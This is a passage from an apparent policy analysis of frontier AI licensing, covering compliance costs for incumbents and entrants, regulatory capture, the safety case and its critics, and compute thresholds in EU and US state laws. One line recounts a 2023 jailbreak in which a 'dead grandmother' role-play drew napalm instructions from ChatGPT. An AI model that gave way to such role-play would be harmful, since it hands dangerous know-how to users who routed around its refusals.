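None of these theories combines the two main costs of a license, the expense of applying and the wait. A simple calculation can, using invented figures. Assume that a license costs a fixed F = $20 million a year and delays each release by d = 1 month. Assume also that a new model earns frontier prices for L = 6 months, until something better appears, and that each company releases a new model every six months. If a company has annual revenue R and earns a share s of it from its newest model, the license costs it roughly

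F/R + s × d/L

of its revenue. The table applies this to four imaginary companies. The incumbent earns half its revenue from its newest model, and the entrants earn everything from theirs.

| Company (all figures assumed) | Fixed cost, share of revenue | Delay, share of revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered incumbent, $60 billion revenue | 0.03% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| Covered entrant, $2 billion revenue | 1% | 16.7% | 17.7% |
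| Covered entrant, $100 million revenue | 20% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Exempt entrant, any revenue | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As critics say, the fixed cost heavily favors the incumbent. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes the danger that only large labs will be able to afford compliance, and *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval regulation, also treats the burden on small and new firms as a concern. But the entrant that pays 20% is unlikely to compete at the frontier anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls training costs an extremely high barrier that leads startups to seek partnerships with larger companies or acquisition by them. For an entrant rich enough to train a frontier model, the delay costs more than the fixed cost of compliance. With these numbers, the fixed cost is larger only for entrants with less than $120 million in revenue.

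A one-month delay takes away a sixth of every covered company's best months but doesn't affect exempt rivals. The incumbent would lose up to $5 billion a year from the delay, 250 times its fixed cost. The actual loss would be lower, because many customers would keep paying for its previous model during the wait. An exempt challenger could use the month to win customers, but only if its model were good enough to make them switch.

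The calculation also assumes that the six months end on a fixed date. If another licensed company releases the better model that ends them, that release will also be a month late, and the incumbent may get its lost month back at the end. If an exempt or foreign developer releases it, the incumbent doesn't get the month back. Who benefits therefore depends heavily on who is exempt. A license that covers every serious competitor mostly hurts the poorer ones, but one that exempts a strong challenger can hurt the incumbents more.

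### Uncertainty about approval

The example assumes that the agency always grants the license. Suppose instead that investors see an 80% chance of approval for a model that would be worth $5 billion once licensed. Before the decision, the model is worth $4 billion to them, and its payoff if approved would have to be 25% larger to offset the risk of refusal. An incumbent faces the same odds on each model but has other income if the agency refuses one. If an entrant spends $50 million a month, it must raise another $150 million to survive a three-month review, and it must find investors before anyone knows the result.

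The rules may also change while a company waits for a license. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that the US government revoked one executive order on AI, replaced it with a deregulatory one, and turned its AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. An investor could reasonably worry that a model trained to meet one administration's rules would also have to meet those of the next.

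Even an honest agency might favor companies it knows. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modeled a regulator under political pressure that must decide how long to wait for more evidence before approving a product. He used the model to examine how an agency that producers had not captured could still protect larger firms. An AI agency that had reviewed three models from one lab might need less time for the fourth. It might also trust an entrant's evidence less, since a company with nothing else to sell has a strong incentive to overstate its model's safety.

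Zucker and colleagues, in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, predict that regulators will treat the first companies in a market better than later ones, even when the later products are better. Two possible causes are regulatory capture and what they call consumer co-optation. In AI, co-optation could mean that customers satisfied with a licensed model stop pressing the agency to approve a competitor's.

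Going first can also be a disadvantage. The first applicant has to wait while the agency works out which tests to require, but later applicants know the tests and can prepare for them. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that pioneers in medical devices face longer reviews than followers. Financially constrained firms are rarer among those pioneers than among followers. In AI, the leading labs would probably face most of these delays, and companies that build similar models later would benefit. But a startup with an unfamiliar kind of model would have to teach the agency how to test it.

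### Predictions that would tell the theories apart

A draft law that exempted newcomers but kept every duty on incumbents would be a good test of Stigler's theory. A company that wanted protection from new competitors should lose interest in the law, whereas one that wanted safer models might still support it even if it disliked the exemption. If companies mostly lobby for weaker duties on themselves, as most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared, they have influence but aren't using it to keep competitors out.

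Salop and Scheffman's theory implies that companies will support the duties that cost their rivals most. For example, a company that owns secure data centers might favor strict rules for data centers and oppose an equally useful rule that it would find expensive. Once a license took effect, rivals should shrink or the licensed companies' prices should rise, or at least fall more slowly than they would have without it. Higher prices alone would not confirm the theory, since useful safety work also costs money.

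If Peltzman is right, the final law should contain concessions to several groups, and it should protect incumbents more during a slump. Yandle's theory predicts that safety advocates and companies will support the same clauses, and that the companies will withdraw their support if an amendment removes their commercial advantage but keeps the safety benefit. If a licensing law that protected incumbents passed with industry support alone, that would suggest the companies hadn't needed the safety advocates.

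Researchers could test capture against Carpenter's explanation by comparing approval times for applicants with equally strong safety evidence. Faster decisions for companies that lobby more would suggest capture, while faster decisions for companies the agency has reviewed before would support Carpenter's explanation. Researchers could also track sales during and after the reviews. If customers move to an exempt challenger while an incumbent's model waits for approval, and stay there afterward, the license has weakened the incumbent.

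## The safety case for licensing, and the objections to it

A license that entrenched the leading AI companies could still be worth having if it prevented a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument that licensing might do so. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at universities and think tanks. They don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper, which also warns that licensing could strengthen incumbents.

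### The argument for acting before release

The argument begins with the fact that developers can release a model without knowing everything it can do. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues mention arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they note that researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Other abilities are discovered only after release. Researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when told to think step by step, according to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a follow-up essay by two of the paper's authors (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024). Customers can also add abilities by connecting a model to a search engine or training it on their own data.

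Even a known danger is hard to contain. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023, one user asked ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story, and it gave instructions for making napalm. Many abilities also have good and bad uses, and the developer often can't tell which a customer intends.

Finally, models spread beyond their developers. Building a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could make one. When Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model that February, users posted them online within a week. Rivals commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within a year or two, and thieves could get a model even sooner.

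The three problems make each other worse. If a developer releases a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, criminals and hostile governments may have copies by the time anyone understands the danger. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as medicine or policing, don't help much then, because neither group will obey them.

### Why penalties may come too late

Anderljung and colleagues first consider a lighter system than licensing, in which a supervisory authority would enforce safety standards by publicly naming companies that broke them, fining them, or in the worst cases barring them from the market. This works for many products because the company is still there to pay and victims can be compensated. But Anderljung and colleagues are concerned with models that could do so much damage that remedies afterward would be insufficient. A company can't pay more than it owns,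 and punishing it doesn't remove copies of the model from other people's computers.

They therefore propose that developers might need a license before releasing a model widely, and possibly before training it. Licensing research is less common than licensing products, but the United States already has similar requirements. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

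The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" supports licensing only "the highest-risk AI activities", and only if evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. It says that licensing the models then in use could be excessive. It also recommends that governments first invest in safety standards, tests and expert staff, since premature rules might lock in bad requirements.

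They warn that licensing could centralize power in the companies that hold licenses, and that a regulator that depends on industry for expertise could come to favor industry. They suggest subsidizing smaller applicants, acting against abuses of market dominance, rotating officials between posts, and making them wait before taking industry jobs. Anderljung and Korinek make the same concession and recommend antitrust enforcement. Neither work estimates whether these remedies would suffice. Still, supporters and critics of licensing agree on more of the economics than their public dispute suggests.

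### Comparisons with airplanes, drugs and reactors

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators in July 2023 that governments had regulated "nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, and sandwiches" reasonably successfully. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) says that in all of these, the provider must show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it, and "If that's not possible, so be it." Anderljung and Korinek argue for putting the burden of proof on the developer because companies know far more about their models than a regulator does.

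Jason Matheny, then head of the research organization RAND, was more worried about theft. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he told a Senate subcommittee he feared that models stolen from the United States would be used to build new cyber and biological weapons. He called for a licensing regime that would require security guarantees before deployment, as Anderljung and colleagues note. He later warned that a model stolen or leaked even once might spread and be impossible to recall, according to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, who testified alongside Russell, outlined a system like the international rules on nuclear technology, the Press Herald reported.

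Amodei adopted the comparison later, in the June 2026 essay that Anthropic released alongside its legislative framework. He explained that he had previously asked only for transparency because in 2023 and 2024 he expected serious risks but couldn't tell what form they would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He wrote that now "the risks are clearly here", and that the best model for regulation was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft designs. He wants frontier models to undergo mandatory testing and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail. His comparison implies stricter rules than Anthropic's legislative texts, under which a developer needs no approval before release. He added that later models might resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need even tougher rules.

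The same day, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

The analogies support requiring approval before sale for some products, but they give less help with what the approval should involve. An aircraft regulator has decades of crashes to learn from and knows what the machine is for. Russell admitted that nobody could yet write a criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that threatened humanity's existence. He also said that licensing providers need not be onerous, since a restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 restaurants open in the United States every year. But permits that light would hardly stop a dangerous model. Requiring the level of proof that a nuclear regulator demands might stop one, but it would also keep out most newcomers.

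### Could a government enforce it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think a government could not enforce a licensing requirement. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they point out that malicious developers can ignore it. Officials could look for these developers by making data centers report heavy users of computation. But as training gets cheaper, finding them would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation.

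Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the falling cost of training a model to a given level of ability. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. If language models followed the same path, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $100 million some four years later. They also estimate that Falcon, one of the best open models when they wrote, cost less than $1 million to train. They conclude that licensing could gain "a few years of time" at most. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) adds that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so a compute threshold would miss some of the models that regulators care about.

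A delay of a few years might be worthwhile, because software companies could use it to patch flaws and laboratories could improve their controls. But Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes highly capable models will remain expensive to develop. If millions of people could make such models, they write, governments might do better to regulate their use and protect society against them.

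Companies now spend billions of dollars on a leading model, and few organizations could hide a project of that size, so a license for the newest models would be easier to enforce than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. But they are still right about older abilities, because whatever is dangerous about today's models will be cheaper to reproduce each year. To keep covering the same danger, a compute threshold would have to fall over time, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest a formula that would lower it automatically. A falling threshold would cover smaller and smaller developers, so the rule that best fits the safety argument would also burden new companies the most.

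### Could concentration make AI more dangerous?

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) that trying to make models safe could itself be dangerous. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. A regulator that insisted on a guarantee would have to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. People inside the licensed companies would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, they would have an advantage over everyone else, including the governments supposed to supervise them.

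Howard expects other people to seek the same advantage through theft, bribery or jobs at the companies or the licensing agency. Like Ng, he would rather regulate what people do with AI. He would also make them liable for harm and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He hopes open models would let far more security and biology experts look for and respond to threats.

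Narayanan and Kapoor describe more ordinary harms from concentration. If thousands of apps run on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. If all employers screen applicants with one model, the same person may be rejected everywhere. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and could influence public opinion on a large scale.

Supporters of licensing reply that making a dangerous model available to everyone is worse than concentration. Liability deters companies that can be sued and have assets to lose, but not terrorists. Closed companies would also keep their weights private even without licensing, so licensing is responsible only for the concentration it adds. This reply doesn't fully answer Howard, because that added concentration may be hard to undo once the law is in place.

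His fear of unequal access has become more plausible. Whoever controls a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview can learn of serious software flaws before anyone else. Amodei himself wrote that AI will soon be so capable that he doubts it can "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". An agency that decided who could build such models would also need limits on its power.

Howard's case for open access looks weaker than it did, at least for the newest models. If everyone gets a model on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaws it finds before defenders repair them. Anderljung and Korinek propose giving defenders access to such systems first. The problem may be harder in biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have a strong advantage over defenders. Howard also claims that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity" because only use does harm. That claim was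 more convincing when models mostly answered questions. Companies now let AI agents take many steps on their own, and an agent can do damage during testing or internal use, before any public release.

### Can regulators define what they would license?

Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ask whether an AI rule would reduce the harm it targets at a feasible cost, and whether anyone could comply with it. They have doubts about licensing on both counts.

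Guha and colleagues compare a 2023 warning about chatbots to an earlier false alarm. In 2010, after scientists created a cell with a synthetic genome, commentators worried that amateurs would soon make deadly viruses at home, which didn't happen. In 2023, MIT researchers reported that students without scientific training had spent an hour with chatbots and received suggestions for four possible pandemic pathogens. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They reasoned that if the chatbots had added little, controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good than controls on models. Anderljung and colleagues agree that testers should judge a model by the danger it adds to what people can already find.

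Mythos Preview has weakened this objection for cyberattacks. Undiscovered software flaws aren't listed in any library, and even Ng now calls the risk legitimate. Amodei's essay offers weaker evidence for the risk of biological weapons. He writes only that such risks "may soon follow", and the danger of cyberattacks doesn't prove that they will.

The doubts about testing have held up better. Regulators can design a crash test because they know how people drive and what happens in collisions. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its developer doesn't know all the ways customers will use it. Companies also update their models often, so the agency must decide which changes require a new license. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already faces this problem on a smaller scale, having approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. It has begun to let some makers get future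 updates approved in advance, but that approval doesn't cover, for example, use on a different group of patients, and frontier models get new kinds of users all the time.

One answer is to test for a few dangers instead of certifying that a model is safe in general. Russell proposed removing from the market any system that copied itself or broke into other computers, but said that passing such tests would not prove a system harmless. Amodei would limit testing to the four risks in Anthropic's framework, which include cyberattacks and biological weapons. A short list makes testing manageable, but a model might still do serious harm that isn't on the list.

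The chosen tests may themselves be poor. Amodei writes that if a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of its compliance work. He says Anthropic has seen this repeatedly with its own voluntary rules, which are easier to change than a law. The measuring tools were also unfinished in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal from OpenAI that June and found that the proposal specified its override of state law far more fully than its tests, thresholds or assessors. The review adds that most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built".

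Vague standards also affect competition. If nobody can say what counts as adequate proof, an agency may refuse nearly everyone, which would turn the license into a ban. Or it may ask the leading labs what proof is reasonable, and those labs will probably describe the tests they already run. More capable models make adequate proof harder to define because they have more abilities to test, but they also make waiting for perfect tests riskier.

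### Delay and the race with China

Sacks objects instead that an AI agency would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (quoted by Kahn) and would handicap the United States against China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints. Guha and colleagues also mention foreign competition, and report that the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. A review that long would take longer than the six months a new model spends at the frontier in the worked example above.

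Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the idea that a country becomes safer by giving up oversight to win the AI race. He argues that AI's national security challenges call for stronger rules. Matheny's concern about theft supports part of this argument, because a lead over China is worth less if China can steal the model. But a government could require better security without licensing releases, so the risk of theft is a stronger argument for security rules than for licensing.

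Faster progress has strengthened the objection that licensing causes delay. Amodei writes that in four years AI went from barely producing coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A month's delay now holds back a larger improvement than it did in 2023, though it may also give testers a chance to find a more serious danger.

### When a license would be worth its cost

A license is worth its cost if the expected harm it prevents is greater than what society loses through delay and weaker competition. In yearly terms, the condition is

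(p₀ − p₁) × H > D + K

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe under the best rules short of a license, and p₁ is the yearly chance with a license. H is the harm a catastrophe would do, D is the yearly cost of delay, and K is the yearly cost of lost competition. Licensing has to be compared with the best lighter rules because safety that audits or disclosure would have achieved anyway is not a benefit of licensing.

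Suppose licensing costs $50 billion a year in delay and lost competition, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. Licensing then breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, since 0.5% of $10 trillion is $50 billion. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured any of them well.

Two people could accept the $50 billion figure, and what it implies about entrenchment, and still disagree about licensing. One thinks the yearly risk is 0.1%. She opposes licensing because even a license that removed all of that risk would save only $10 billion a year. The other thinks the risk is 2%, and he supports a license if he expects it to remove at least a quarter of that. If a new study showed that entrenchment was bad enough to double the cost to $100 billion, she would have another reason to oppose licensing. He would need the license to remove at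 least half the risk, and might still think it could. Better evidence about competition would mostly change the minds of people close to the break-even point.

Extinction widens the disagreement, because people don't agree on how to value it in money. If it counts as $1 quadrillion of harm, a license costing $50 billion a year breaks even by lowering the yearly risk by one in 20,000, a difference too small for any test to detect. Anyone who puts the harm that high could justify almost any license by guessing that it would help a little, so critics want evidence that a proposed rule would work.

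Larger expected benefits from AI also increase the loss from delay. Russell estimated that general-purpose AI could bring benefits with a present value of about $14 quadrillion by raising living standards everywhere. If licensing postponed all of those benefits by one month, the loss would be about $57 trillion at a discount rate of 5% a year. Extinction would forfeit the whole amount. Counting only these benefits, licensing would have to reduce the total risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to break even. This threshold would be the same if the benefits were ten times smaller.

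Concentration can also change the risk itself. Anderljung and Korinek note that competitive pressure grows with the number of developers, so developers might take more care if there were fewer of them. Howard, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects concentration to create single points of failure and dangerous differences in power. People who agree on how many companies a license would keep out could therefore still disagree about whether keeping them out makes a catastrophe less likely. If the critics are right, p₁ could be higher than p₀, in which case the license would fail the test even if it cost nothing.

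## Which companies would be covered, and what compliance would cost

A licensing law would hold back a challenger only if it covered that company and made its project noticeably more expensive. The United States has no frontier license, so its costs can't be measured directly. But the European Union and three US states have laws that single out developers of the largest models, and a licensing law would probably use similar tests to decide which companies it covers.

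### How to estimate training computation

Most of these tests count training computation in FLOP. For an ordinary language model, a good estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the token takes about four more, because the software then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change.

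Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ threshold in the US state laws. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models P counts only the active ones. V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Yet V3 outscored every other open-weight model in a 2025 comparison cited in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025).

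*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a much smaller training effort, provides figures for estimating the cost of a given number of FLOP. That effort used about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips for 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies the chips ran at about 65% of their top speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 19 million chip-hours, or 80 days on 10,000 chips. The table assumes one chip rents for $4 an hour and also shows the cost if the chips run at only 30% of top speed.

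| Training run | FLOP | Cost at 65% of top speed | Cost at 30% of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU line | 10²⁵ | $8 million | $17 million |
| The example above | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $28 million | $60 million |
| US state line | 10²⁶ | $77 million | $165 million |
| Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of | 5 × 10²⁶ | $380 million | $830 million |

These figures cover only the final training run, not failed experiments, salaries, data or the chips that serve customers. The estimates are consistent with what Anthropic has disclosed about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates from its test scores that training used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

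### The thresholds in current law

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) compares the tests in the four laws. New York's RAISE Act originally had a separate $100 million test for computing costs, but amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's language. Illinois chose the same thresholds.

| Law | Computation test | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
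| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million a year, for the strictest duties | Describe each model publicly, report safety incidents, protect whistleblowers; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Publish a safety framework |
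| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Publish a safety framework |

None of these laws requires a license, so developers can release a model without approval. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to judge them. In California, a developer must report a safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. It leaves open which companies California should cover.

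A startup that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earns $100 million a year must report incidents to California and describe its model publicly, but California's revenue test exempts it from the additional duties for large developers. The EU law has no such exemption, so a licensing law that used the European test would cover many more newcomers than one that used California's.

Federal proposals combine the tests in other ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would cover a developer only if it both trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and spends at least $100 million a year. At the prices in the table, a training run of that size costs about $100 million, so the spending test excludes almost no developer that meets the computing threshold. It would exclude more developers as computation gets cheaper. The broader tier of the proposed FRONTIER Act, as the Foundation for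 American Innovation describes it, covers developers that have spent $1 billion or more on development and whose revenue exceeds $50 million. The act would exempt a startup that spends heavily but has no revenue, which Anthropic's framework would cover.

### How many developers are above each line

Epoch AI's detailed list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from 12 developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and Saudi Aramco. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Developers often publish too little to calculate a model's compute directly, so Epoch AI estimated many of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

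Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶. Grok-3's estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Several OpenAI and Google models have no numerical estimate and could also be above 10²⁶.

The 10²⁶ group has surely grown since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. A license would bind developers, and 30 models would mean about 11 developers if each had as many models above the line as the average developer on the mid-2025 list. On that estimate, a license with California's computation test would apply today to roughly the dozen companies that people already think of as the frontier, plus a few trying to join them.

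By 2030, the same projection reaches 235 models, with a range of 61 to 528 across its slower and faster scenarios. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

### What compliance costs

The larger dollar figures in this debate are estimates for a different kind of law. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's 2024 AI law would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its economic output by $7 billion. That law targeted discrimination by AI systems and covered ordinary businesses that use them, so the projection is very weak evidence of what a rule for a dozen developers would cost.

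Startup groups have also objected to frontier laws. Policy experts at Engine, which lobbies for entrepreneurs, argued in 2025 that the RAISE Act's audit and transparency requirements would make it harder for startups to build products, according to S&P Global. New York has since narrowed the act. The App Association warned that a patchwork of state AI laws would impose heavy costs on small businesses, but conceded that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

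Others expect a light burden. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill "very light-touch". John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that often opposes regulation, compared the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

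The list of duties allows a rough estimate of the cost. If a large developer assigned ten people to California's requirements at $400,000 each a year and paid outside lawyers another $1 million, it would spend $5 million, or 1% of revenue for a company right at the $500 million threshold. A smaller frontier developer with fewer duties might need two people, at a total of $800,000, which is at most about 1% of the cost of a 10²⁶ training run. Even if the true costs were several times higher, they would be small compared with the cost of the model. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that the state can also seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

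Two developments could lower the cost. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. One set of paperwork might therefore eventually be enough everywhere. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI systems will automate many compliance tasks cheaply. That would help small developers most, because they have the fewest lawyers, but it would not shorten the wait for an official's decision.

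Getting a license would cost more than complying with these disclosure laws, because it would add an application, government tests and a wait for approval. The $20 million a year assumed in the earlier worked example is four times the estimated cost to a large developer under California's law. An entrant spending $1 billion a year would use 2% of its budget on licensing. Each month it waited would cost another $83 million in continued spending.

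### How a fixed line catches too many developers

A compute threshold is meant to indicate how dangerous a model is, but Maldonado points out that the 10²⁶ figure never had a strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose it in 2023 for the next generation of models, since no model on the market had reached it. Grok-3 became the first known model to cross it in February 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held after Grok 4 appeared in mid-2025, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a company could cross the state threshold with 4% of that. The supply of chips is growing too. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You,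 2026).

As computation gets cheaper, a fixed computation threshold covers developers with less money. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that costs between $77 million and $165 million now would cost between $19 million and $41 million in four years, which many more startups could afford. The European law lets officials change its threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the law contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. California only requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

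Sacks made this complaint about Anthropic's draft bill in October, writing that its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. He has a point about the computation threshold alone, because a training run of that size already costs less than $20 million, as the table shows. But Anthropic's June framework also had a revenue test and a spending test, and few startups would meet either. His warning is persuasive only if the bill drops those tests or leaves the dollar amounts unchanged for many years.

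### How strong models stay below the line

A fixed threshold also misses models that may be as dangerous as those above it. A developer can build such a model through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March amendments removed that provision.

Reasoning models create another gap. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error) to work through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1 gets better results when it has more time to think. No threshold counts this extra computation, because it happens during inference, when the finished model is run. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics,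 though it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither the EU law nor the revoked US executive order on AI tied any duty to inference. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to reach frontier ability while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a model after training.

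How to count the computation used to train a model is also open to dispute. A developer may use one model to write the training data for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count that computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that keep learning after release. A developer near the threshold has a reason to choose whichever answer keeps it below. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes accounting standards to limit such gaming without discouraging developers from using computation for safety.

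The EU AI Act lets officials classify a model by its abilities even if it falls below the training-compute threshold. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the threshold to decide most cases anyway, because the AI Office has few staff and needs a simple cutoff. He thinks the system depends on a small, familiar group of leading companies, and that reasoning methods could let many more companies build frontier models.

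These gaps would let some challengers avoid a license, but they would help incumbents too. An incumbent could distill its own licensed model into a small one that needs no license. A newcomer without a large model would have to train its small model on a rival's outputs, and the rival could cut off its access. Lawmakers could also respond to the gaps by lowering the threshold, which would then cover the efficient newcomers that were originally exempt.

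The right threshold depends on what "frontier" means. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* distinguishes models at the current cutting edge from models above some fixed level of risk. If lawmakers want to cover the cutting edge, the threshold has to rise as the leaders advance, and a company two years behind them needs no license. If lawmakers want to cover a fixed level of risk, as the safety case for licensing implies, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Maldonado wants CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. Such a definition would match the risk better than FLOP does, but investors could no longer tell from a startup's planned training budget whether it would need a license.

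### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large developers, whatever models they build. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year, though they offer the amount as an illustration. Lawmakers would decide separately what to require of these developers, from disclosure to the close supervision that nuclear plants get. A licensing law could therefore use the same spending threshold, although Ball and Ramakrishnan do not recommend licensing.

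They compare frontier AI to banking. A regulator can approve a drug once because it stays the same afterward, whereas careless management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight. An AI company can also cause harm in ways that have little to do with a particular model's size. It might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or have hundreds of small models work together. Rules for the whole company can address all of these risks without requiring officials to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

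The proposal also answers part of the objection that such rules would entrench the leading companies, because a high spending threshold exempts small companies and, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's view, reduces the pressure toward concentration. Ball later joined the White House science office and now works at OpenAI, which such a rule would cover.

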